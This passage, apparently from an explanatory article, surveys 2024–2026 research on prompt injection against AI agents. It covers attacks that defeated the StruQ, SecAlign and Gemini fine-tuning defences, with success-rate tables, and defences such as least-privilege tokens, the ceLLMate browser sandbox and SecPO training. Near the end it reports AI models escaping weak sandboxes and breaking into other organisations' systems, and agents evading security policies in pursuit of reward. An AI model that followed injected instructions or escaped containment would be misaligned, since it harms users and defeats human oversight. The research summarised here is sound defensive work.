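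The team then tried the injections computed on 1.5 Flash against the newer Gemini 2.0 Flash. These succeeded 89% of the time, compared with 85.5% for injections from the random search, so using the scores had added almost nothing. Labunets and colleagues suggested that the newer model might be better at following instructions, including an attacker's. Google has since replaced all of these models, so the percentages are weak evidence of how its current ones would perform.

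The researchers told Google about the problem on 18 November 2024. In early April 2025 Google set a minimum for the learning rate, which controls how much each step of training changes the model. It also made the service process at least four examples at a time, so that a reported loss no longer belonged to a single example. These changes addressed the attack directly, but Labunets and colleagues doubted that such limits would work as a general solution, because honest developers also need detailed feedback and sometimes want small learning rates. OpenAI had introduced its own minimum learning rate around January 2025, before the team reported anything to it.

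### Testing models trained to ignore injections

A company could try to make the model resistant to injections instead of closing off sources of scores one by one. Two academic systems, StruQ and SecAlign, train a model to follow instructions only in the part of its input marked as the user's request, and to treat the rest as data. Special markers separate the two parts, and a filter removes any copies of the markers from outside text. StruQ trains the model on examples of injections it should ignore. SecAlign trains the model to prefer the answer to the user's request over the answer to the injected one.

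StruQ and SecAlign had both reduced the success of handwritten injections to nearly zero. A standard search algorithm, Greedy Coordinate Gradient (GCG), still beat StruQ about 60% of the time, but SecAlign had appeared to stop almost all of its attacks. Pandya, Labunets and colleagues (2025), in *May I have your Attention?*, suspected that this result reflected GCG's weakness more than SecAlign's strength. They found that GCG's usual method of choosing replacement words worked barely better than choosing at random.

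Their own attack started the search with a different score, based on attention, which is the weight a language model gives to each earlier part of the text as it writes each word. The team searched for added text that would shift this weight from the user's request to the attacker's instruction. They concentrated on the parts of the attention mechanism that most affected the answer, then finished the search with the ordinary loss.

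They tested versions of Llama-3 8B and Mistral 7B that SecAlign's developers had trained. The attacker tried to make the model begin its answer with a particular word. The table compares the two attacks at different lengths of added text, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words).

| Added text | Llama-3, GCG | Llama-3, attention attack | Mistral, GCG | Mistral, attention attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
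| 20 tokens | 12.5% | 20% | 32.5% | 75% |
| 25 tokens | 32.5% | 57.5% | 57.5% | 77.5% |
| 30 tokens | 35% | 60% | 60% | 80% |
| 35 tokens | 45% | 72.5% | 70% | 82.5% |

StruQ did worse. GCG alone broke 23 of 40 examples on Llama-3 and 28 of 40 on Mistral. The attention attack then raised the totals to 31 and 38.

A few extra tokens made a large difference, especially on Llama-3. Changes to an image must stay small to avoid being obvious, but a long email or web page has plenty of room for extra text. Pandya and colleagues therefore recommended that developers test defences against increasing amounts of added text. They also recommended varying the starting text, because an attack's success could depend on a lucky choice.

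The study assumed an unusually powerful attacker who knew the model's weights and all the text it was given, including the user's request. The team admitted that this is often unrealistic, though StruQ and SecAlign's developers had tested their systems under the same assumption. The experiment was also small, using 40 of the 208 examples in the original test set after the team dropped 10 for lack of computer memory. The team tried to make the models write a fixed word but did not try to make them leak a private conversation, which is harder. Both models were small even by 2025 standards, and their makers have since released newer ones.

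These results refute the claim that SecAlign stops nearly all optimised attacks, but they don't measure how often an outsider could break a commercial agent. That October, *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) provided stronger evidence against relying on such training. It tested 12 defences, including StruQ and a later version of SecAlign, and broke most of them more than 90% of the time with attacks adapted to each defence.

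## Limiting what agents can do: defences and public positions, 2024 to 2026

While his group was attacking agents, Fernandes was also working on ways to restrict them. In a November 2024 talk at UC Irvine, *Least-Privilege Authorization for the Internet*, he complained that many real systems operate with maximum privilege, taking access to everything whether or not they need it. His examples included AI agents like ChatGPT and Zoom's access to a user's Google Calendar.

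His remarks to IT Brew that autumn had the same target. An Anthropic employee had just shown off a lunch order placed by the company's model Claude, which prompted Fernandes to ask about a website that changes the number of pizzas. He described his attitude to new technology as "tempered excitement". For example, he will ride with electronic gear shifters, but since his bicycle study he prefers wired ones.

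### Zoom, Gmail and a log of past actions

The calendar example came from work with Leo Cao, Luoxi Meng and Deian Stefan in San Diego. When someone connects Zoom to Google Calendar to schedule video calls, Zoom gets a token that lets it view and edit every event on every calendar, though it needs access only to the events it created. In *Stateful Least Privilege Authorization for the Cloud*, Cao, Meng and colleagues (2024) gave two reasons for this excess access. First, the developers of the service that holds the data define the permissions, and they cannot foresee what every outside app will need. Second, the service checks each request without any record of earlier ones, so it cannot identify which events Zoom created.

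Their design lets the app's developer supply two small programs for the service to run. One keeps a log of what the app has done, and the other checks each new request against that log. If Zoom tries to change an event, the second program rejects the request unless the log shows that Zoom created the event. The app stores the log so that a service with millions of users does not have to hold logs of unlimited length or give strangers free storage for illegal material. The service keeps only a short cryptographic fingerprint of the log for each event, which is enough to detect whether a thief has altered the log or swapped it for an older one.

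The same method works for an assistant like ChatGPT that plans trips by searching a user's Gmail for bookings. The assistant needs to read each message only once. If its token allows only one read per message, someone who steals the token cannot read any message the assistant has already read. In tests, the checks made a request involving a single item take 4.3% longer.

App makers have a reason to use this design because stolen tokens embarrass them. But the service still has to agree to run their programs, and the design doesn't protect against a dishonest app maker. It also assumes that the developer knows in advance what the app needs. That is reasonable for a calendar add-on but not for a general-purpose agent, whose needs change with every user request.

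### ceLLMate

Fernandes's group addressed this problem for browser agents with ceLLMate, a sandbox it released in December 2025. A browser agent works in the user's own browser, which may be logged in to email, shops and a bank. A malicious page that takes control of the agent can misuse all those accounts.

Rules that limit what an agent clicks and types are brittle because a click is only a position on the screen. The same click might open a photograph on one page and place an order on another, and a redesign can move the button. The user cares about orders, but the rule can refer only to clicks, a mismatch that security researchers call the semantic gap.

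ceLLMate checks the browser's requests to websites instead. However an agent presses the "buy" button, the browser has to send the shop's server a recognisable message before an order goes through. Under the design, each website publishes a list, called an agent sitemap, that matches such messages to named actions like "view cart" and "place order". The website or another trusted party also writes rules about those actions. A browser extension then checks every request against the rules in force.

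Suppose a user asks an agent to check out their Amazon cart if the total is under $50. Before the agent opens any page, a language model reads the request and picks the smallest set of rules sufficient for the task. Here the rules let the agent view the cart and place an order of up to $50, and the user confirms them. If the cart comes to $80 and a malicious product review leads the agent to place the order anyway, the extension recognises the order, reads the total from the page and blocks the request. It would also block an attempt to delete the user's email, because the task gave the agent no access to Gmail. The spending limit alone would allow two orders of $49, so the extension can also count orders and permit only one. The idea of counting orders came from the cloud-authorization work.

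The team tested ceLLMate with WASP, a benchmark of prompt injections against browser agents. WASP's own attacks were too weak to test a defence, as they achieved their full goal less than 17% of the time on every model the team tried. The team therefore wrote scripts that acted like an agent under the attacker's complete control. The scripts attempted the benchmark's 12 attack goals on GitLab, a site for managing software projects. These goals included deleting projects and stealing access tokens. The user's task required only reading and writing comments on an issue, and ceLLMate blocked all 12 attacks.

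This is better evidence than a low success rate against a fixed set of injections, because a cleverer injection could not have given the attacker more control over the agent. But every attack tested needed an action that the rules prohibited. The team left out WASP's Reddit scenarios, where the attacker mostly wants the agent to post phishing links or harassment. ceLLMate cannot stop that kind of attack, because the agent has permission to post and only the content is harmful.

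ceLLMate slowed browsing modestly. A series of 11 page visits took 13.93 seconds without it and between 14.94 and 16.02 seconds with it, or 7.25% to 15% longer depending on sitemap length. Agents usually spend much longer than that waiting for the model.

Choosing the rules is less reliable. Three commercial models picked exactly the right set in at least 94% of tasks in each category tested (shopping, travel and software projects). Some of the mistakes gave the agent more access than it needed, and one model confused a wish list with a shopping cart. The user's confirmation is meant to catch such errors, but the SmartThings survey had found that even experienced programmers misjudge what a permission allows. ceLLMate also refuses vague requests, such as "purchase a coffee maker", which doesn't name a shop.

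Adoption is probably the larger obstacle. The researchers wrote their GitLab sitemap by hand, and website operators would have to write their own and update them whenever their sites changed. Where a sitemap is missing or wrong, the user has only the protection that exists today.

### The case for distrusting the model

In 2025 Fernandes argued in a talk at a UC San Diego summit on generative AI that the principles used to secure whole computer systems can also protect AI systems. He and five co-authors developed this argument in *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025). They compared training a model to be always helpful and harmless with writing software that is always helpful and harmless. Decades of experience had shown that computer security cannot depend on software behaving that way.

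*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (May 2026), by a larger group, made the case more directly. Four of its 14 authors work at Google, which has also part-funded Fernandes's group. Google sells agents and so has an interest in how people think about securing them, although telling customers not to trust the model does little to promote them.

The argument begins with the *trusted computing base*, the parts of a system that must work correctly for the system to be secure. On an ordinary computer, these include the core of the operating system and its reference monitor, which does the same job as the one in FlowFence. Engineers try to make these parts predictable enough to test thoroughly, or even prove correct.

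A language model is not predictable in this way, because it can give different answers to the same request, and a small change in wording can produce a very different answer. Nobody has specified exactly which actions it should refuse and when, so nobody can prove that it will refuse the right ones.

Occasional failures are a bigger problem when attackers look for them than when they happen at random. Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a monitor that correctly blocks unauthorised access 99% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 1% chance of getting through, an attacker who made 100 attempts would have a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Training had not solved this problem for image classifiers, and Christodorescu and colleagues thought it was not solving it for language models either. They concluded that an agent's designers should treat the model as an operating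 system treats a downloaded program, and have something outside the model enforce the limits on what it can do.

The case for distrusting the model depends on how well training can withstand an attacker's search for questions the model gets wrong, more than on randomness. Cryptography also allows a tiny chance of failure, which is acceptable because mathematical assumptions limit it. A model that always gave the same answer to the same question would still have no such limit, and its consistency would not prevent the attacker's search.

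As evidence for outside controls, Christodorescu and colleagues analysed 11 real attacks on agents. In all 11, information flowed where it should not have, and at least six attacks exploited excess privileges. In one, a malicious document could plant an instruction in the long-term memory of ChatGPT's Mac app, which would then send the user's later conversations to the attacker. The app should not have let a stranger's document write to trusted memory. In another, the programming agent Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but its developers had overlooked one that could leak a programmer's secret keys.

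These cases show that old security principles can explain the new attacks, but not that an agent built on those principles would have remained useful. Some of the suggested fixes also need a classifier to decide whether text or a web page is safe, which brings an unpredictable component back into the trusted part of the system.

### Three unsolved problems

The 2026 paper names three research problems that stand in the way of such agents. One is separating instructions from data. Ordinary computers can mark a region of memory as either data or runnable code, whereas a language model receives everything as one stream of text. An agent also has to follow some of the instructions it finds, such as a tool's documentation, so a rule against following any of them would make it much less useful. Even perfect separation would not be enough, because false data can still lead an agent to the wrong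 action. For example, an agent may ignore every command on a web page but still copy a fraudulent account number from it.

Another problem is turning a user's request into a precise policy and checking that the two match. A phone app's developer can list the permissions it needs because its job is fixed, but an agent's job changes during a conversation. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on a GitLab issue and then asks for a summary of it. The agent needs different access for the second task, but by then it has read text that strangers wrote. Clearing its memory before choosing new permissions would be safe but would erase anything useful it had learned. Many policies also depend on words like "sensitive", whose meaning varies with the situation.

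The remaining problem is information flow control. FlowFence's labels could build up unnecessarily in a smart-home app, and a language model makes this much worse, because any part of its input may have influenced any part of its output. The safe approach is to give every output the labels of all the inputs, but after a few steps everything has every label and the labels no longer help. The paper suggests estimating how much each input affected an action, for instance by removing the input and seeing whether the action changes. Such an estimate would be weaker than FlowFence's guarantees.

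### Could better training be enough?

The main objection Christodorescu and colleagues consider is that a sufficiently robust model would make outside controls unnecessary. These controls require engineers to redesign products and can make agents slower and less capable. The researchers reply that "fully robust" is hard even to define, because the model would have to judge perfectly what the user wants and whether an instruction might cause harm. They also consider unpredictable behaviour unacceptable when an agent can delete or leak important data.

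Training has improved considerably, however. In October 2026, Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026) published *SecPO*, which corrects two weaknesses in Meta-SecAlign, a later version of SecAlign. Meta-SecAlign's training discourages large changes from the original model, to keep the new one useful. But the original follows injected instructions, so this also preserves some of the behaviour the training is supposed to remove. SecPO instead compares the new model with the answer the original would have given without the injection. It also trains on much stronger attacks, choosing the best of up to 240 attempts.

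The researchers tested the SecPO model on AgentDojo, a benchmark for agents that use tools, using an attack from *The Attacker Moves Second*, published a year earlier. They allowed the attacker 800 attempts per task. The attacks succeeded 8.8% of the time against the SecPO model, compared with 78.8% against Meta-SecAlign. The SecPO model performed about as well as the undefended one on nine tests of ordinary ability.

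This weakens the claim that attackers always beat trained defences with little extra effort. But the attacker still succeeded on about one task in 11, which is too many for an agent that can spend money or delete files. A firm spending limit would still apply when an attack succeeded. The two approaches work together, and Christodorescu and colleagues present outside controls as an addition to robust models.

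They also argue against a proposal to have other models check the agent's inputs and outputs. Similar models tend to make similar mistakes, so text that manipulates the agent may also get past the models checking it. ceLLMate uses a language model to choose from prepared rules, but that model receives only the rules and the user's request. It can make mistakes, but a malicious web page cannot cause them. SkillFence had relied on browsing history for the same reason.

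### The limits of outside controls

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) raise a problem for both approaches in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They imagine an email that asks for a travel refund and says the head of department has approved it. The email contains no suspicious command, and whether the agent should comply depends on whether the claim is true. An agent that ignores the claim will reject genuine approvals, while one that accepts it will pay fraudsters. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that any fixed rule must sometimes make one of these mistakes. In their tests, attacks that invented a plausible context succeeded 96.7% of the time against an email assistant that had resisted more than 99% of standard attacks.

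The argument is informal, and it applies when the agent cannot independently check a claim. A system could sometimes do so by looking up the approval in a trusted database. But the argument does show a limitation of ceLLMate, which can enforce a $50 limit however persuasive a web page is, but cannot determine whether a $40 invoice is genuine. *Securing Agentic AI* (2026) adds that harm can come from a combination of actions that each look acceptable, so checking them one at a time is not enough. ceLLMate's order counter handles only a simple case of this problem.

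A more basic worry is that a capable model will break out of whatever people build around it. The 2026 paper mostly leaves this aside. It excludes existential risk and deception by models on the grounds that they arise from a misaligned model and involve no outside attacker. The distinction matters less for a sandbox. ceLLMate's extension works the same way whether the hostility comes from a stranger or from the model itself, and its scripts imitated a completely hostile agent. But the scripts only attempted forbidden actions and did not look for flaws in the extension or the browser, as a model with strong hacking skills might. In the longer paper, Christodorescu and colleagues acknowledge that agents may try to evade a security policy in pursuit of a reward.

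By autumn 2026 several organisations had disclosed that their models had escaped weak sandboxes and broken into other organisations' systems. One incident involved OpenAI and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. These cases are strong evidence that a weak sandbox will not contain a capable model, but they do not show how well a carefully built one would work.

In October, Fernandes was one of 420 scientists who signed *An Open Letter on AI and Cybersecurity from the Scientific Community* (2026) in response to the incidents. The signatories wanted stronger containment and more research on alignment to make models behave more predictably. The letter's position is broader than that of the 2026 paper because it includes a model's own misaligned goals among the reasons for containment.

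The letter recommends that organisations working with models capable of hacking immediately adopt strong containment and, at first, disconnect those models from the internet by default. It also calls for an international body to set standards and record containment failures, which organisations would have to report and eventually make public. Disconnection is practical for many tests, but it would make a browser agent useless. For models that need the internet, the signatories said that the actions a model may take should depend on how well people can predict the consequences, and that AI and security researchers would need to work together to find the right balance.
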